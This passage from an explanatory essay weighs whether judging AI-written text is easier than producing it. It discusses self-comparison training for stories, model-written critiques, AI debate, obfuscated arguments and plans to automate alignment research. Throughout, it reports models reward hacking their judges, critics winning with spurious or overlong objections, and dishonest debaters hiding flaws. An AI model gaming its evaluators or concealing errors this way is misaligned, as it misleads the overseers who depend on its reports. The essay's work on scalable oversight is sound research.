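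Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between recognising and producing facts, but mainly while models were still learning them. They trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it. After further training on a different cure, the models named the new one but still accepted the old one. The gap may therefore arise partly because models accept too much.

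### Picking the best of several stories

Motwani and colleagues tested whether two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, could recognise good fiction more easily than they could produce it. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the pick with five other stories written for the same prompt. The picks won more than half of these comparisons even when N was 2, and they won more often as N grew. The larger model gained more from choosing than the smaller one.

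This shows that the small models' preferences agree with GPT-5.2's more often than chance. GPT-5.2's verdicts served as the ground truth, so unless it is a good judge of stories, the result doesn't show that the picks were better. Language models can share tastes that people lack, and Li and colleagues found that leading models usually preferred a model-written section of a paper to the expert's version.

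*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test with human readers. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A separate judge model, trained on more than 43,000 pairs of stories that readers had voted on, chose the best and worst of each 64. People who compared the two tended to agree with the judge. This is better evidence that a model can pick out good stories, but the best and worst of 64 should be unusually easy to tell apart. The test also does not show that a writer can judge its own work unaided, because the judge was a separate model trained on readers' votes.

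### Training a model on its own comparisons

If a model can recognise its better drafts, training can reward it for writing more like them. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small training step of this kind raises average quality in proportion to the gap. The proof covers an idealised step and requires the gap to be positive at that moment, so it doesn't guarantee that a long course of training will work. Their method has four steps:

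1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. Training makes stories like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion, up to a total of 13. The newest counts for half the reward and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

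Judging one criterion at a time gives the model more information about what to change. Under the researchers' assumptions about close comparisons, a single verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a separate verdict would. Adding criteria over time is meant to change the target before the model learns to exploit it.

The researchers first trained models on single criteria for 200 steps each. The stories kept improving on the criterion in use, but their overall quality peaked near step 100 and then declined, so the researchers chose 100 steps. When they used a fixed rubric with absolute scores, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's did not consistently improve. Some of these stories also contained stray symbols mid-sentence. GPT-5.2 judged overall quality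 on this benchmark.

The new method did better, and a blind human comparison confirmed the result. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's story to the untrained version's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate (0.548). The researchers found no sign that the annotators favoured longer stories.

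This is good evidence that a model can improve its writing by judging its own drafts, with no human verdicts in the training. But the annotators compared the trained model only with the version before training. When GPT-5.2 compared it with the larger, untrained Qwen3-14B, the trained model still lost 72% of the time, down from 98% before training.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions from HealthBench, the medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The table separates the effect of adding criteria gradually from the effect of comparing answers in pairs.

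| Training method | Stories: wins against untrained model | Health answers: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Fixed rubric, paired comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing rubric, paired comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

With a growing rubric, paired comparisons added 18.2 percentage points to the win rate for stories but only 1.2 points to the improvement in health answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify, so absolute scores already work well for them. This is plausible, since "clear plot structure" has no obvious passing mark. However, their example of an easy criterion is whether an answer lists *all* the side effects of a treatment, and judge models often miss omissions.

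### Ranking two texts

The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate three tasks: ranking two essays, certifying that one is good enough to act on, and finding a flaw that its writer had reason to hide. Christiano's everyday examples and Wentworth's cases involving adversaries mostly concern different tasks.

The evidence that good writing is easier to recognise than to produce is strongest for ranking. One model that could write only mediocre stories ranked them well enough to learn to write better ones, and human readers confirmed the improvement. Judge models can also rank stories written by people. Fein and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, in which one story had clearly more votes than the other. The best general-purpose model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time, and judges trained on earlier votes reached 78%.

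Ranking becomes much harder when the texts are close in quality or differ only in style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts without obvious errors or large differences in length. For each pair, at least two of three expert annotators had agreed on which text was better. General-purpose judge models averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the best specially trained judge reached 81.8% on the English pairs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

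However, training does not always produce a competent judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked models which of two stories was more creative. Every judge given further training failed a basic competence check that the original models passed. On scrambled text, some kept choosing the same position.

People are not consistently good at ranking either. The lawyers who compared legal work in pairs went against the intended order about a third of the time. So the gap in ranking is real but largest for texts that differ clearly. It may be small or absent for two strong essays on opposite sides of a question, which are often the ones a council has to choose between.

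### Certifying one text

In Motwani and colleagues' method, the average score in each group of eight stories is always one half, however good or bad the stories are. This helps in training because the model cannot raise the average by flattering the judge. But the scores also cannot show whether a story is good enough, since the best story in a group may still be bad.

Judges that rank texts sensibly may still give unhelpful absolute scores. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained Qwen3-4B's stories over the untrained model's 59.2% of the time. But when it scored the stories separately, the trained model's average was slightly lower, at 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A judge model gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several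 other qualities, so those scores could not be used to rank the stories. Human readers saw little difference between the AI-written stories and ones by people.

One could certify an essay by ranking it against another known to be good enough. Examiners do something similar when they compare a script with a sample answer at a grade boundary. But this requires a suitable reference essay and a judge who can rank the two reliably. For example, comparing an essay about closing a street in one town with an excellent essay about a closure in another would not show whether the first had left out nearby villages.

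Wentworth gives examples of work that is hard to check even when nobody is trying to deceive. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he describes reading a paper about the biology of inflammation after skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or misused statistics, but a paper without them might still be wrong, and the paper alone does not contain enough information to tell. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may need a large and expensive investigation to find out whether their own part was to blame.

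Christiano's strategy of rejecting unclear work makes certification easier. Suppose half of all essays are sound, and a strict reader accepts 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. About 89% of the essays this reader accepts will be sound, and a writer whose sound essay is rejected can revise it. A council could work well with such a reader. But no study described here has shown that readers of essays achieve rates like these, and measuring them would require knowing which essays were sound. Evidence from conferences suggests that reviewers are better at rejecting poor work than at identifying the best.

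### Detecting a hidden flaw

The same strict reader is much less useful if writers learn what the reader misses. If they hide the faults in flawed essays so well that the reader accepts 80% of those too, only half of the accepted essays will be sound, the same share as before anyone read them. The reader is as careful as before and may even feel more confident, because fewer essays seem doubtful.

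A writer who wants to hide a flaw also has less work to do than the reader, because the writer needs to hide it in only one place while the reader has to check the whole essay. In a memo with 40 factual claims, the writer can falsify the one that is hardest to look up, or mislead by leaving something out. Christiano accepts that writers have this advantage and thinks it explains almost all cases where checking is hard.

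No study described here shows that unaided readers can detect such flaws in an essay with less effort than it takes to write an honest one. In related tasks, reviewers for the *BMJ* missed most of the planted errors, although nobody had adjusted those errors to get past them, and people who talked with persuasive AI models were poor at spotting false claims.

Training can create the same problem without anyone intending to deceive, as it did when Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion for too long. A developer who relies on a judge's ranking during training therefore also relies on the judge to detect flaws that training has favoured because they are hard to see.

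Christiano answers that the judge need not find the flaw alone. Finding a security hole in a long program may take weeks, but confirming it is usually much easier once someone points to the faulty line and explains how to exploit it.

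## Can critics and debate make arguments cheaper to judge?

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) proposed using AI models to point out flaws for people to check. For example, when one language model writes a large program, a second could identify a faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, so a programmer would only have to confirm the bug. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including sport, smartphones and academic research, though he accepts exceptions such as secret codes, which are easier to write than to break.

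The same help could make the council's memo quicker to judge. Looking up all 40 of its factual claims takes 200 minutes, but checking a critic's eight most serious objections, at five minutes each, takes 40 minutes. A critic can also point out omissions. If the critic objects that the memo leaves out the villages without buses, a councillor who has never heard of them can check a bus timetable to confirm that they have no service.

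If the critic raises no objection, though, the memo may be sound or the critic may have missed something. Leike acknowledges the same limit for programs.

### Model-written critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the idea on short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People listed as many faults in each summary as they could. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any they agreed with. The people who saw critiques found about 50% more faults than those who didn't, in roughly the same time.

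The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. The last two rows of the table are about these.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the misleading summary's writer accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

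The last row suggests that the critiques did not simply lead people to make false complaints. The biggest increase was in criticisms of coverage, meaning things the summary should have included. One summary, for example, described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game. The original text contained everything a summary could have included, so these omissions were the easier, closed kind. Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

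Models may also detect flaws that they do not put into words. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between pairs of summaries. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticisms. Choosing by the model's ratings gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models.

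The models may have used knowledge in their ratings that they left out of their critiques. But they may also have relied on clues, such as a writer's style, that can predict flaws but aren't flaws themselves. The result also varied by task, and choosing by critiques worked better than choosing by ratings on reading comprehension and addition tasks. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

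### Training a critic against a writer

Newer work trains the critic together with the writer. In the main experiment of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model played both roles. It solved a competition-style mathematics problem as the writer, then argued against the solution as the critic. A weaker judge model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

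The problems had known answers, but the researchers used the answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the writer learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the writer's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

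The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early trials its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which the writer's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

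A critic can protect a judge from some reward hacking if the judge can reject the critic's bad objections. This is easier in mathematics, because an objection to a calculation is usually right or wrong. A bad objection to an essay, such as that it gives too little weight to shopkeepers' fears, may be harder to reject.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

A writer who can answer the critic can expose bad objections. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that provides the most true and useful information. They hoped the debaters would lead the judge to a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

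One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice mistakes 91 for a prime and says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must say how many of her 26 primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

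| Range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, none in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, so Alice loses. This took six additions and one test, whereas counting the primes directly could have taken 100 tests. For a range up to a million, 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the correct total and split it correctly, Bob could not have won, because every path would have led to a number she had classified correctly.

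A debate in words can work similarly. Suppose one model recommends closing the high street to cars. The other model objects that most shoppers drive in from villages without buses. The first replies that the council is about to open a car park around the corner, and the second answers that the car park will have only 20 spaces. The judge can look up the number in the planning application. Each model had a reason to mention what the other had left out, so nobody had to list everything relevant to the closure.

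Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and present it as something to test in each setting.

### The complexity result

Without help, a judge limited to fast computations can answer only the questions in P. If one adviser supplies certificates, the judge can also confirm answers to questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two debaters, the same judge can answer every question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Researchers generally believe it is much larger than NP. It includes counting primes in enormous ranges and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

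Alice's claim is true if she can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, at every turn, until the judge agrees with her. There may be far too many possible debates to examine. But if both sides play perfectly, a single debate has the same winner as a search through all of them.

The judge does not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any question debate can decide, the number of points the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of points.

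These results assume that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computation, that the question is exact, and that the judge decides the final point correctly. "Is this essay good?" isn't exact enough for the theorem to apply. Irving and colleagues describe the link to real debates as only an analogy.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often remove this advantage with what they call an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows where the flaw is.

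Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a challenge number known to have smaller factors, though nobody has published them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. They accept that a judge might find this particular argument suspicious.

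They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both "A is true" and "If A is true, the conclusion follows". Exactly one claim is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

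An honest argument can also be long and vulnerable to a single error. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could argue that the whole approach looks suspicious. The reply was that an expert may sense this from having solved many similar problems but be unable to justify it to the judge.

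When debaters have limited ability, therefore, Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. A memo with 40 factual claims may be short enough. A report that combines hundreds of studies is harder to search, and help with judging is most valuable for such reports.

Researchers have tried to solve this by changing the rules of debate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published work on one such design, called prover–estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained language models to use it on long texts with checkable answers. In *When Debate Fails*, they reported problems with the incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

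### Experiments with known answers

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and argued for different digits by revealing a total of six pixels to a judge program. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false answer at the start.

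Results with language were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early studies. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a passage. Michael and others in 2023, and Khan and others in 2024, found that debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and others found in 2024 that, when debaters lacked this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate.

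Carro and colleagues ran a more recent test with 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false answer. The judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. They also tested AI judges.

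| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gains in the first and fourth rows are unlikely to be luck. The third row is much weaker evidence. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. The AI judges had no comparable gains in most settings.

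Each side in these debates had three turns of up to 100 words, so reading a debate took less than three minutes. Debate corrected some of the judges' mistakes, but they were still wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible reason for the mixed results with AI judges. They found that on problems in programming, logic and mathematics, debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues cite another condition this team found for debate to help, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

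All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions instead, so it could measure which side persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right. Studies of persuasion have found that those can be very different. None of these experiments tested whether debate helps people judge the quality of an essay.

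### When the last point needs judgement

The debate about the high street ended with the fact that the car park will have 20 spaces. The councillors must still decide whether 20 is too few, and whether trade matters more than children's safety. They could learn from more rounds of debate how many shoppers drive in and how many accidents happen each year, but they still could not look up whether trade matters more than safety.

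Debate is still useful, because a councillor who knows that the decision depends on weighing trade against safety is better placed than one who has a 3,000-word essay and no idea which parts matter. Debate can narrow what a judge has to decide and better inform the decision, but the judgement's reliability still depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues themselves thought a reader could believe that debate works for telling photographs of cats from those of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also worried that people might ignore good arguments against what they already believe.

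Debate doesn't suit disputes about emphasis well, because it works by choosing one claim to examine. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could make a series of true claims that together gave a misleading impression. If the honest debater disputed any one claim, the judge would find it true. They responded by letting debaters also argue about which answer is better given everything said in the round. The honest debater can then attack the framing, but the judge must make the kind of overall judgement that debate was supposed to avoid.

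Weighing evidence causes a similar problem. In the prime-counting debate, one error was enough to refute Alice's total. But suppose the case for closing the street rests on the ten towns, a survey of shoppers and a trial weekend. Rain on the trial weekend would weaken the case without refuting it. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if its supporter has overstated it. They say this needs testing, since people often find such arguments hard to judge.

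A debater may also argue that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument when the debater can justify it, but a judge who accepted it too readily would never learn anything. For two strong essays on opposite sides, "too close to call" may be the right verdict, but the judge would have no known correct answer to check it against.

### Errors where reviewers do not look

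Irving also co-wrote a recent warning about relying on such methods, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines plans to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend. Somebody must eventually combine the findings into an estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

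A task is *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI system is hard to supervise, because people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. If developers train models to win reviewers' approval on a task like this, the mistakes that remain will mostly be the kind that reviewers miss.

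Bowkis and colleagues class ordinary writing as an easy fuzzy task because they think people can give models reliable feedback on it. This fits the evidence that readers can rank stories that differ clearly in quality, but it fits less well with the evidence that readers often disagree about strong essays. Bowkis and colleagues' example of a hard task, working out what a body of research shows, is also the main purpose of many essays and policy reports.

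Their other concern is that separate pieces of evidence may share a hidden weakness. Suppose ten studies each look for a dangerous fault in an AI system, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the fault is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Each study may report its results and uncertainty correctly, so examining the studies one at a time will not reveal the problem.

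Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no satisfactory way to handle this. Debate breaks a claim into parts that together imply it, but here the difficulty is in combining the parts. Barnes and Christiano did let debaters state the probability of one claim given another. That helps when the debaters know how the claims are connected, but the ten studies may share an assumption nobody has noticed. Some of the parts, such as how relevant one experiment is, will also need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

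### Starting with research that can be tested

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research. He would start with research that experiments can test, such as studies of whether a training method makes models deceive people less often. He thinks people can evaluate this work about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Once AI systems could do this work well, they would run many experiments on evaluation methods, and people would use the best ones to judge conceptual research, which nobody can test directly.

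Some of these experiments would create ground truth where there usually is none. Researchers could insert errors into philosophical arguments and test whether critics or debates help judges find them. They could ask models to forecast events in a simulated society, then run the simulation. They could also train models on problems of moderate difficulty and see whether the skill carries over to harder ones.

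Carlsmith's goal is also fairly modest. He wants AI systems that match the best human researchers, so expert judges would be assessing work at their own level. He doubts that debate could help judges who are far below that level very much. He suggests that a large team of untrained people would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory even if they could listen to AI models debate it.

The two positions overlap, since Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot. They differ on how much such experiments would show. Researchers can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, so a judge who finds most planted errors may still miss the errors that matter. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the related objection that a method that produces good answers and one that produces answers people like may get the same results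 on problems people can check, but could give different answers on harder problems, where nobody could tell which was right.

Another critic asked how anyone could check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has no important gaps. Carlsmith replied that developers face much the same problem when they ask a model for ways to make AI training more efficient, and that they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But a developer who misses one good suggestion can still measure whether the others work, whereas a single missing consideration can reverse an argument's conclusion.
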